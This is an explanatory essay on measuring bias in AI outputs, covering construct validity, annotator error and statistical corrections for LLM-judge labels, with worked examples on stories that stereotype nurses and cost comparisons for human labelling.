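Some measurements avoid this regress because people can check them directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites research showing that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but that men do so more often and by more. Anyone with a ruler can measure this differential error. There is no such direct check for whether a story stereotypes nurses. Jacobs and Wallach call a concept like stereotyping a construct, meaning something that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can.

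Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right if both could make the same mistake. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but they would all share the flaws of arrests as a measure of crime. Similarly, a language model judge may agree with human annotators because it learned a stereotype they share from text by people like them.

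Jacobs and Wallach recommend collecting several kinds of evidence for construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the intended concept. They compare validity to the absence of statistical bias, but treat it as a matter of degree that no single test can settle.

Validity differs from reliability, which is whether a method gives the same result each time. A judge that labels the same answers the same way twice is reliable, but it could make the same mistakes both times.

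### Measuring whether a story stereotypes nurses

In *Position*, Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. The broadest is the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by "this story stereotypes nurses". They might mean that the nurse is a woman, that she obeys doctors without question, that she is endlessly caring, or that the story sexualises her.

The next level is a stated definition. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 stories about a nurse. The nurse is a woman in 90 of them and needs a doctor to explain routine nursing care in 12. Even if the annotators make no errors, an evaluator who defines a stereotype as "the nurse is a woman" finds stereotypes in 90% of the stories, while one who defines it as "the nurse lacks basic professional competence" finds them in 12%.

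Neither definition is quite right. Most nurses are women, so one story about a woman nurse is hardly evidence of a stereotype, but a set of 1,000 stories with no male nurses might be. The competence definition can be applied to individual stories, but it misses stereotypes that aren't about competence. Many evaluations let annotators decide what counts as a stereotype. *Position* criticises two widely used stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, because crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, including whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

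The third level is the instrument, which includes the annotators, their instructions and the rule for combining their answers. The fourth is the measurements, such as "12% of the stories". Separating the definition from the instrument lets nurses challenge the definition without having to understand the software.

*Position* and Jacobs and Wallach describe seven tests of validity. Here is how an evaluator could apply them to the nurse stories:

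| Test | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the labels look reasonable to nurses and colleagues? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover the main stereotypes about nurses and leave out unrelated things? |
| Convergent validity | Do the labels agree with those from a method that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Can the labels tell a stereotyped story from one that is only sad or hostile? |
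| Hypothesis validity | Do the labels confirm something already known, such as that asking for clichés produces more stereotypes? |
| Predictive validity | Do the labels predict something outside the definition, such as complaints from nurses? |
| Consequential validity | If developers suppress the flagged stories, will they also suppress nurses' accounts of sexism at work? |

Tests like these can expose a faulty reference. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model that US health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted future costs as a substitute for their needs, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. When researchers compared the predictions with patients' health, they found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs understated their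 needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this.

*Position* also answers evaluators who say that they already check their instruments against labelled datasets. Wallach and colleagues reply that this covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that a commonly used dataset may never have been validated itself. Others object to the cost of consulting social scientists or affected groups. Wallach and colleagues reply that evaluators can use the framework without such consultation, but that it is wise when a lot depends on the result.

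A harder objection is that convergent validity brings the regress back, since it requires a method that someone has already validated. The other tests reduce this problem because they can use evidence besides labels, such as complaints or patients' health, but someone still has to decide that complaints are a sign of stereotyping. *Position* accepts that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough.

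People disagree about how to define bias, which is a reason to doubt that it can be measured meaningfully. In *Undesirable biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues argue that researchers can still make progress if they state their assumptions, as psychologists have made progress in studying intelligence without an agreed definition. But a test of ability can work differently for different groups, and a measure of bias could have the same problem.

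### The trait and the evidence for it

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, use college admissions to explain this problem. A college may care about traits such as ability and perseverance, but it observes only exam scores, grades and questionnaires. They call the traits the construct space, the observed features the observed space, and the possible outcomes the decision space. In their definition, a decision process is fair if people with similar traits get similar decisions:

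if trait distance(x, y) ≤ ε, then decision distance(x, y) ≤ ε′

Here x and y are two people, and ε and ε′ set how close they must be to count as similar. The college can't check this directly because it can't observe the trait distance, so it needs an assumption about how the traits relate to the features.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the distance between two people's features differs from the distance between their traits by at most a small amount δ. If the college's decisions also preserve the observed distances to within δ′, then people whose traits are within ε of each other get decisions within ε + δ + δ′. Fairness then follows from treating people with similar features similarly.

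The other assumption is "we're all equal", which holds that every group has nearly the same distribution of the trait. A gap in exam scores then comes from the exam or from unequal circumstances. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students. Under this assumption, giving groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination. If the groups do differ in the trait, that policy disadvantages members of the stronger group.

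*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) writes the two assumptions as Y′ = Y (the trait equals the observed feature) and Y′ ⊥ Z (the trait is independent of the group). *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that these assumptions contradict each other when the observed feature differs between groups.

Human labels in a fairness evaluation have the same problem as a measuring model. Suppose annotators label 20% of the stories about group A and 28% of those about group B as demeaning. Some or all of that gap could come from errors that differ between the groups. If errors affect both groups' rates equally, the true gap is 8 points. If the stories about the two groups are equally demeaning, the true gap is zero and the annotators' errors differ by 8 points. A true gap of 3 points and a 5-point difference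 in errors would also fit. More labels from the same kind of annotators would not show which of these is right.

Published studies make such assumptions too. When Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on a new collection of tweets, AAVE tweets were more than twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be labelled offensive or abusive. They interpreted this as bias, and said in a footnote that they assumed tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average. Their experiment on annotator instructions didn't need that assumption because all three groups of annotators labelled the same tweets.

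One could therefore object to Friedler and colleagues that an experiment can replace the assumption. For example, an evaluator could change only the name in a reference letter, as in the earlier swap tests, and see whether the annotators' ratings change.

The evaluator still has to assume that the name should not matter. That is reasonable for a reference letter, but not for every text. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider, which is why Sap and colleagues asked some annotators to consider the author's race. An annotator who ignored the author's identity would label both uses the same way and get one wrong.

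### Whether any evaluation can be unbiased

Everyone who writes a definition or labels a story has arguably absorbed some stereotypes. Whether this rules out an unbiased evaluation depends on what "unbiased" means.

A fairness evaluation can be statistically unbiased even when the people or models doing the measuring hold stereotypes. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 stories about nurses and chooses a panel of three nurses as the reference standard, so that a story counts as stereotyped if most of the panel, following written instructions, say it is. If the panel would label 1,800 of the stories as stereotyped, the true rate relative to that standard is 18%. The evaluator can have the panel label a random sample of 500 stories, and the average result over many such samples will be 18%, even if all three nurses are prejudiced against men in their profession. With the right statistical correction,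 an evaluator can also get an unbiased estimate from a measuring model that encodes stereotypes.

*21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), notes on a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reports that COMPAS scores are statistically unbiased as predictions of rearrest. The scores could still be biased as predictions of reoffending.

In the social sense, an unbiased evaluation needs a neutral reference, and data alone can't prove that a reference is neutral. The same labels can fit different true gaps between groups, and choosing between those gaps requires an argument about what the concept includes and who should judge it. "Fair" also has several defensible meanings. Critics called COMPAS unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending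 for both groups. A score like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' rates of reoffending differ, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that the choice between the standards is about values, not measurement.

Evaluators can choose their own reference, which is a good reason not to treat statistical unbiasedness as sufficient. An evaluator could declare CLIP's labels to be the reference for gender, and CLIP would then have no errors. Statistical unbiasedness still has some value, because other people can reject a reference once the evaluator has declared it. Few would accept that a person in a picture looks like a man just because CLIP labels them as one.

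Some evaluations are better than others, even though no reference is provably neutral. Some disagreements are about facts, such as what a phrase means in AAVE, and annotators who know the dialect will make fewer mistakes. Evidence can also count against a reference, as data on patients' health counted against predicted costs.

Sometimes the choice of reference barely matters. If an image generator shows women in three of 100 pictures of doctors, any reasonable way of labelling perceived gender will show that it falls far short of an even split. But if only one panel finds that a chatbot's stories demean one group more often than another, and the gap is two percentage points, the evaluator can report how that panel judged the stories but has little basis for saying that the chatbot treats the groups differently.

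## Testing a measuring model and correcting its errors

After choosing a reference, such as the majority label of a particular panel, an evaluator can estimate the measuring model's error against it and correct for that error. The evaluator first changes only the group cue in finished outputs to see whether the measuring model's labels change, and compares its labels with a second model's. People then label a random sample from each group. The evaluator uses their labels to estimate error rates for each group, corrects each group's result separately, and reports the uncertainty in the corrected gap between groups.

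In the example from the second section, 20% of the chatbot's stories about each group are demeaning. The measuring model catches 90% of the demeaning stories about each group, but it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless stories about group A and 15% of those about group B. The measured rates are therefore 22% for group A and 30% for group B.

### Changing only the group cue

As with the reference letters earlier, the evaluator changes only the name in each finished story, so any consistent shift in the labels comes from the measuring model. Suppose 20 of 200 stories gain a flag when the name changes from group A to group B, and four lose one. The net shift is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13. Without this pairing, using 200 separate stories per group, the margin of error would be almost 9 points, too wide to distinguish the same shift from chance. The evaluator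 also needs a baseline, such as swapping one group A name for another.

An evaluator might hope to skip this step and estimate the measuring model's preference from scores it has already produced. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this fails for judges that compare answers in pairs. In their model, the judge responds to

apparent quality = θ + c × x

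where θ is the answer's real quality, x is 1 if the answer has some feature and 0 if not, and c is the judge's preference for that feature. Adding 0.4 to the quality of every answer with the feature and subtracting 0.4 from c leaves every prediction unchanged. The same is true of the letters for Emily and Tamika in an earlier example. Scores of 8.0 and 7.6 fit two equally good letters and a penalty of 0.4 for Tamika's name, and they fit a weaker letter and no penalty just as well.

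In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data fitted every such split equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The data could determine the preference only when the judge also saw the same content with and without the feature. Xu and colleagues tested elaborate wording, not group cues, but the same algebra applies to a cue such as a name. Across 15 judges, they found that the preference varied widely, from strong in several cheap models to absent in the leading ones, so testing one judge reveals little about another.

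Swapping the names can also correct part of the error without human labels. If the evaluator scores every story under both names and averages the two results, the name affects both groups equally. In the example, the measured rate would be 26% for both groups. The false gap would disappear, but the rate would still be too high.

A related method, from *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), adjusts the judge's scores. It first measures how far the scores move after changes that preserve the meaning of an answer, such as reformatting. It then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, which guarantees that such a change will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.99 with the original rankings.

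The guarantee covers only the outputs tested and changes whose effects are no larger than those measured. It also offers little protection against a false gap between groups. If a judge scores every letter about group B 0.4 points too low, adding noise that averages zero doesn't remove that error, and shrinking the scores reduces real and false gaps by the same factor.

A measuring model can pass the swap test and still make differential errors. For example, it may misread phrases that the chatbot uses mostly in stories about group B, and those phrases stay in the text when the name changes. Some cues, such as the gender of a person in a photograph, also can't be changed alone.

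### Comparing with a second model

The evaluator then labels the same outputs with a second model, preferably one trained on different data, and counts disagreements separately for each group. Suppose the two models disagree on 6% of the stories about group A and 16% of those about group B. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Their error rates for group B therefore add up to at least 16%, so at least one model is wrong on 8% or more of those stories. The evaluator can't tell from this comparison which model that is, but can see where human labels are most needed.

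Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models often share errors, and Törnberg concludes that switching models will not reliably remove them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example with systems instead of social groups. Two judges from different companies, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers to biology questions from two smaller models. Fiedler summarised each judge's quality as

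J = TPR − FPR

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the judges had a J of 0.38 and 0.53. On answers from Gemma 3 12B they managed only 0.09 and 0.18. Both judges were far worse at marking the same system, so a second judge would have repeated the differential error of the first.

### Labelling a sample from each group

To correct the errors, the evaluator needs a validation sample, a random subset of outputs labeled by both people and the measuring model. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 stories about each group, and the sample matches the true rates exactly. They find 40 demeaning stories in each group, and the measuring model flagged 36 of them. It also flagged 8 of the 160 harmless stories about group A and 24 of the 160 about group B.

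The estimated false positive rates are 5% and 15%, a difference of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the sample is large enough to show that the measuring model treats the groups differently. The true positive rates are less certain, with a margin of about 9 points each, because they depend on only 40 stories.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that when the true rate is low, uncertainty about the true positive rate matters less than uncertainty about the false positive rate. In their formula for the variance of a corrected rate, the false positive rate's uncertainty has a weight of (1 − b)² and the true positive rate's has a weight of b², where b is the true rate. If the true rate is 20%, the first weight is 16 times the second. They suggest labelling about ten truly positive and ten truly negative examples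 first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

### Correcting each group separately

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that needs no model of how the errors arise:

corrected rate = (mean machine label on the unlabelled outputs) + (mean of human label − machine label on the validation sample)

The second term estimates the measuring model's average error. For group A, people called 20% of the sample demeaning and the measuring model flagged 22%, so the correction is −2 points. For group B, the correction is −10 points. If the model flags the expected 22% and 30% of the unlabelled stories, the corrected estimate is 20% for both groups.

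This works on average for any measuring model, however stereotyped. If the model's rate is 10 points too high, then on average the first term is 10 points too high and the second term is −10, which cancels the error. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator".

The correction removes a false gap only if the evaluator computes it separately for each group. A single correction from the pooled sample would subtract 6 points from both figures, which gives 16% and 24% and leaves the gap at 8 points.

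Pooling is even worse with another common correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Lee and colleagues apply to language model judges:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With separate error rates, the correction gives (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 20%, for group A and (30 − 15)/(90 − 15), also 20%, for group B. With a pooled false positive rate of 10%, the correction widens the gap from 8 to 10 percentage points.

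| Correction | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| Prediction-powered, pooled | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Either method, separate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The gap widens because the formula divides by J, so a worse measuring model magnifies any mismatch between groups. Fiedler studied the same problem in comparisons between systems. In the biology test, correcting both systems with the same error rates reversed the sign of the difference between them, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. In simulations where J differed by 0.3 between the systems, the shared correction gave worse results than no correction.

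Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. The interval for the difference must include zero for the systems to share a correction, but that alone doesn't justify sharing one. In the chatbot example, the difference in J is 0.10, but with 200 labels per group its interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.25. An evaluator who used a shared correction because the interval includes zero would report a gap of 10 points that doesn't exist.

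The Rogan–Gladen formula has one advantage over the prediction-powered correction, which needs a validation sample that represents the full set. The formula works even if the share of demeaning stories in the sample differs from that in the full set, as long as the error rates are the same in both.

### What the correction assumes

The sample has to be random within each group. If annotators label only the shortest stories, or skip those they find confusing, the measuring model's errors on the sample may differ from its errors on the other stories. A sample from last year's chatbot may not represent this year's either. The measuring model also has to be finalized before anyone uses the human labels. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches the validation sample needs a fresh sample to estimate its errors.

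The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. If the panel mislabeled 5% of the harmless stories about group B as demeaning, the corrected rate for that group would be 24% on average. The evaluator would report an incorrect gap of 4 points, and the confidence interval would account for sampling error but not for the panel's mistakes.

### Reporting the uncertainty

For a corrected rate, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

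corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (machine − human) / n + variance of machine label / N)

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number of unlabelled ones. With 200 and 800 stories, the margin is 4.4 points for group A and 5.9 for group B. Human labels alone would have given 5.5 for each, so the measuring model made the estimate for group B less precise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the measuring model contributes:

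corrected rate = (mean human label on the sample) + λ × (mean machine label on the rest − mean machine label on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the measuring model. The best value depends on how closely the machine labels match the human ones. Here the best value is 0.63 for group A and 0.46 for group B.

| Method | Margin, group A | Margin, group B | Margin, gap |
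|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.5 points | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.4 points | 5.9 points | 7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 3.8 points | 4.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Measuring model, uncorrected | 2.6 points | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |

The uncorrected measuring model has the smallest margins of error, but these don't account for its statistical bias. Its interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 12 points and excludes the true value of zero. The best corrected interval includes zero, but it would also include zero if the corrected gap were 5 points. An evaluator who needs to detect gaps that small has to collect more human labels.

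### How many human labels the measuring model saves

Suppose the evaluator can get machine labels for an unlimited number of outputs. The random error in the average machine label then disappears, and what remains comes from the part of the human labels that the machine labels can't predict. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels, that part is 1 − ρ² of the variance:

variance of corrected rate = (1 − ρ²) × (variance with human labels alone)

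Variance falls in proportion to the number of labels, so human labels alone would need 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels to be equally precise. Dorner and colleagues call this the sample efficiency factor. For yes-or-no labels, the correlation follows from the true rate b, the observed rate r and the two error rates:

ρ² = b(1 − b)(TPR − FPR)² / (r(1 − r))

For group A, this is 0.16 × 0.7225 / 0.1716, or 0.67, which gives a factor of about 3.1. For group B, it is 0.16 × 0.5625 / 0.21, or 0.43, which gives a factor of 1.75. To match the precision of 400 human labels, the evaluator needs about 131 for group A and 229 for group B. The group that the measuring model handles worst needs the most human labels, so splitting the labels equally leaves that group's estimate the least certain. With only 800 unlabelled stories per group, the factors fall to 2.2 for group A and 1.5 for group B.

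The savings are very small when the behaviour is rare. If only 1% of stories were demeaning and the error rates stayed the same, the factors would be 1.15 and 1.04, because false alarms would far outnumber correct flags.

### The limit of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ, provided that the labels are yes-or-no, the samples are random and the method uses no other information about the outputs. They also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if

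0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ score of the system under test

On a knowledge test, this condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the system it marks, which is common when the system is new. The experiments used MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no judge labels, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

In a fairness evaluation, the system's score is the share of its outputs that are acceptable according to the reference. The condition then means that the judge agrees with people no more often than a judge that always answers "acceptable". If 20% of stories are demeaning, the condition holds when agreement is 80% or lower. The measuring model in the example agrees with the correct labels on 94% of the stories about group A and 86% of those about group B, so the limit does not apply to either group, although the factor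 for group B is still below 2.

If only 1% of stories are demeaning, the condition holds for agreement up to 99%, which covers almost every judge. The limit therefore applies mainly when the behaviour being measured is rare, as in most evaluations of systems already trained to avoid open stereotypes. It doesn't apply to measuring the share of women in pictures from a balanced generator, because any useful classifier agrees with people more than half the time. The best detector in Lyu and colleagues' tests labelled 92% of women and 99% of men correctly, which would give a factor of about 6.

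Published judges vary just as much. Kappa is close to the correlation when people and the judge find bias about equally often. If that holds here, Kumar and colleagues' kappa of 0.79 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The kappa of 0.31 in Hida and colleagues' check corresponds to a factor of only 1.1, so that judge would save about a tenth of the human labels, even though it agreed with people on 79% of answers.

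The proof also assumes that the evaluator samples outputs uniformly. Sampling separately within easier and harder types of output might do somewhat better, but in Dorner and colleagues' own tests it rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of 2 for leading models.

### Can a small sample reveal a stereotype?

Törnberg is right that the usual check, a small human-labelled sample, is unlikely to reveal the effects of names and dialect. If a tenth of the texts are in AAVE, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 of them. If the share labelled "toxic" rose by 9.1 percentage points, the average in Törnberg's dialect experiment, about two more of those 20 texts would be flagged, too few to distinguish from ordinary error.

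Sampling within each group solves part of the problem, and matched pairs solve more of it. The table shows roughly how many texts an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, if people and the measuring model disagree on about 10% of texts in each group and about 10% of the pairs change label.

| Shift in the measuring model | Human labels per group | Matched pairs, without human labels |
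|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points (Black name, "aggressive") | 11,000 | 5,400 |
| 6.0 points (Black name, "self-disciplined") | 440 | 220 |
| 9.1 points (AAVE, "toxic") | 190 | 95 |

Human-checked samples of a few hundred texts per group can therefore reveal the larger shifts, but almost no human-labelled sample is large enough to detect the smallest name effects. Matched pairs can reveal those too, because a model can label many pairs at little cost.

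A group-wise correction also protects evaluators from shifts they don't detect. Törnberg's objection applies to people who trust the machine labels once they find agreement acceptable. The correction instead subtracts each group's estimated error, whether or not it is statistically significant, and widens the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in that estimate. With 200 labels per group, a shift of 1.2 points would be too small to detect, but it would also be small compared with the reported margin of 5.9.

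The objection is harder to answer when the annotators share the measuring model's stereotype, because the estimated correction is then close to zero. Matched pairs can still show whether the model and the annotators react to a name.

### Methods that use more information

The corrections described so far use only the machine's label. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) also uses other information about each case. Its method audits medical classifiers by comparing measures such as true positive rates between groups. Within each group, the method learns from the labelled cases to predict the correct label from the classifier's score and details such as age and insurance. It then fills in the missing labels with these predictions and computes the rates.

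One study tested whether a model detected depression equally well in white and non-white patients. Only 872 patients had expert labels, and another 28,766 had none. The study's method cut the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5%, equivalent to having 1.77 times as many labeled patients. The study found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance between the two groups.

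Gao and Gronsbell's simulations also show how filling in missing labels can produce wrong estimates. An older method assumes that the scores follow a particular mathematical form. When that assumption was false, the method understated the gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels instead of 400, that rate fell below 40%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Gao and Gronsbell avoid this problem by always including the classifier's score and decision in the prediction, which makes the errors average out even if the rest of the formula is wrong. Their method requires the labelled cases to be chosen at random and so far covers only two groups. Its intervals also became too narrow when the smallest group had about 40 labels.

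Some evaluators need a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether fewer than 25% of stories are demeaning. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit to the rate the measuring model would report, then lower it by a margin for uncertainty about the error rates. The test controls the risk of passing an unsafe system, but a less accurate measuring model makes it harder for a safe one to pass. In the chatbot example, the limit becomes 22.4% for group A and 28.9% for group B. The observed rates are 22% and 30%, so the chatbot passes for group A and fails for group B. Comparing these verdicts would wrongly suggest that it demeans group B more often, when the true rates are equal.

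Another approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), estimates the true rate and both of the measuring model's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges based on the validation sample. This prevents a few odd labels from producing implausible estimates. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, and by up to about 30% when the outputs were also split by the measuring model's confidence.

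If the ranges are wrong, the result has a statistical bias that more data won't remove. When 1% of outputs are bad, a small error in the assumed false positive rate shifts the result 99 times as much as an equal error in the true positive rate. Using group A's range for group B would bring back the problem of pooling. The method also handles only yes-or-no labels.

*A CALLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) studies judges that choose between two answers, and corrects the judge's confidence instead of the final rate. The method uses human preferences and embeddings of the answers to find where the judge is overconfident or underconfident, then adjusts its scores to match the human preference rate within many groups at once. If this succeeds for a social group, the average score for that group equals its true rate.

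Across five sets of human preferences, the judge's largest calibration errors fell by a median of 64% for answer order, 60% for answer length and 46% for the model family that wrote the answers. Giving the method each comparison's group reduced the errors further in every case. The share of comparisons in which the judge chose the answer people preferred also rose by about 4.6 percentage points.

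None of those groups was a social group, so the gain for gender, race or dialect is unknown. If nobody names the group, the method can correct only errors that leave a pattern in the embedding. An evaluator can avoid this limit by naming the groups in advance. The method's guarantee also weakens for rare groups, where human labels are scarcest, and the corrected scores still reflect any stereotype in the human preferences.

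## When labelling every output by hand is worth the cost

An evaluator who corrects a measuring model already pays people to label a validation sample, and could instead pay them to label every output in a complete manual evaluation. A cheaper option is to have them label only a random sample and leave out the rest. The evaluator can also have people label a validation sample, use a model to label many more outputs, and correct the model's average error as the previous section described.

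All of these designs can give an unbiased estimate of what the chosen panel would say, so the choice between them depends on cost and precision. If the outputs are a fixed set, such as the 600 letters that a hiring tool wrote last year, labelling all of them leaves no sampling error. But if the aim is to measure how a chatbot behaves in general, labelling all 1,000 stories it wrote for an evaluation still leaves sampling error, because it could have written different ones.

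### How many labels a gap needs

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's stories about each of two groups are demeaning. If people label n stories per group and nobody uses a model, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 490 labelled stories per group, and a margin of 2 points requires about 3,070. The measuring model from the previous section had a sample efficiency factor of 3.1 for group A and 1.75 for group B. If we use that model to produce far more labels than humans do, the 5-point margin requires only about 160 human-labelled stories for group A and 280 for group B.

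A margin of 5 points is not enough to detect a gap of 5 points reliably, because the estimate would fall short of significance about half the time. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for planning around this. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, with equal samples and plenty of machine labels, it is

labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [v_A(1 − ρ_A²) + v_B(1 − ρ_B²)] / gap²

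Here v is b(1 − b) for each group's true rate b, and ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels in that group. If the true rates are 20% and 25%, the evaluation would need about 1,090 stories per group with human labels alone, or about 475 with the measuring model as well.

The evaluator needs a small pilot to estimate ρ before using this formula. Chen and colleagues found that the formula is still usable but least accurate below about 25 human labels, and that most of the benefit comes from the first 10 to 20 machine labels per human label. In one of their tests, a model's labels for pancreas cells matched the correct ones almost perfectly (ρ² = 0.98), but with only 500 unlabelled cells available, they reduced the number of human labels needed from 785 to 306.

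Pairing outputs can also reduce the number of human labels needed, whether or not a model is used. In a fairness evaluation, a pair could be two stories from the same prompt with different names. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested pairing on machine translation, where two systems translate the same sentence. Using unpaired sentences raised the average variance of the corrected comparisons by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Pairing usually helped human-only evaluations even more, so it makes sense to try it before adding a model. With paired outputs, the model's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the difference between the two human scores, and a model that labels single stories well may predict that difference poorly.

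### The break-even cost

A measuring model saves money if

set-up cost + cost of machine labels < outputs people no longer label × annotators per output × cost per judgement

The set-up cost includes writing and testing the prompt, running the pilot and doing the statistics. The rest is the cost of labelling. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six crowdworkers a total of $416, including platform fees, to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. That is 8.3 cents per comment, compared with about 0.1 cents for a label from GPT-5.2.

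Some comments went to three or six people, so the crowdworkers made about 8,150 judgements at roughly 5 cents each. They worked for 26 hours, or about 11 seconds per judgement, at a cost of $16 an hour. A short story takes longer to read than a TikTok comment, and at one minute per story, the same hourly cost comes to 27 cents per judgement.

Specialists cost far more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per judgement as an illustration, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. The table shows the most an evaluator could spend on the model before hand labelling with three annotators per story becomes cheaper. It includes a case in which only 1% of the stories are demeaning and the evaluator wants a margin of half a percentage point.

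| True rate and margin | Stories labelled by people, no model | Stories labelled by people, with model | Break-even at 27 cents | Break-even at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 5 points | 980 | 440 | $440 | $8,100 |
| 20%, 2 points | 6,150 | 2,760 | $2,700 | $51,000 |
| 1%, 0.5 points | 6,090 | 5,560 | $420 | $7,800 |

Setting up and checking a measuring model can easily use more than $440 of a researcher's time. For a single, fairly coarse comparison that crowdworkers can label, the evaluator may as well have every output labelled by hand. A model is much easier to justify if the evaluation needs specialist labellers or a narrow margin of error.

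Using one annotator per story instead of three would cut the labelling bill by two thirds, but could distort the result. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, whether or not a story is demeaning, a real gap of 5 points would shrink to 4 on average. The majority of three such annotators would be right 97.2% of the time if their errors were independent, giving an average measured gap of 4.7 points. Clearer questions can also help. In a pilot with a single broad question, Hakimi and colleagues' annotators barely agreed (kappa 0.175). Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale when the team asked separately whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively.

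For an evaluator who does use a model, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a square-root rule for dividing the budget between cheap and expensive labels. For group A, where three human judgements cost 81 cents and a machine label costs 0.1 cents, the same reasoning gives about one human-labelled story for every 40 that the model labels. In the paper's experiment, giving expensive labels to 5% of the outputs ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of giving every output an expensive label. Those expensive labels came from a stronger language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would match human judgements.

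### Rare harms

As the previous section showed, the efficiency factor for group A falls to about 1.15 if only 1% of stories are demeaning. Out of 10,000 group A stories, the model would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so using it saves only 13% of the human labels for that group. It saves only 4% for group B.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model would save few labels when they planned a study of skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. To detect a change of one percentage point, the study would need 1,334 expert labels without a model. The best of three models reduced this to 1,296, even though it ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time.

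These figures assume that people label a simple random sample. A model can be much more useful for choosing which outputs people label. Suppose the evaluator divides the stories into flagged and unflagged groups, has people label some of each, and weights each group's result by its share of all stories. If about half the labels go to flagged stories, the half-point margin needs roughly 2,150 human-labelled stories in total instead of 6,090. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) finds an even larger advantage in choosing training data for rare-event forecasts, but there the researchers already know which cases are positive.

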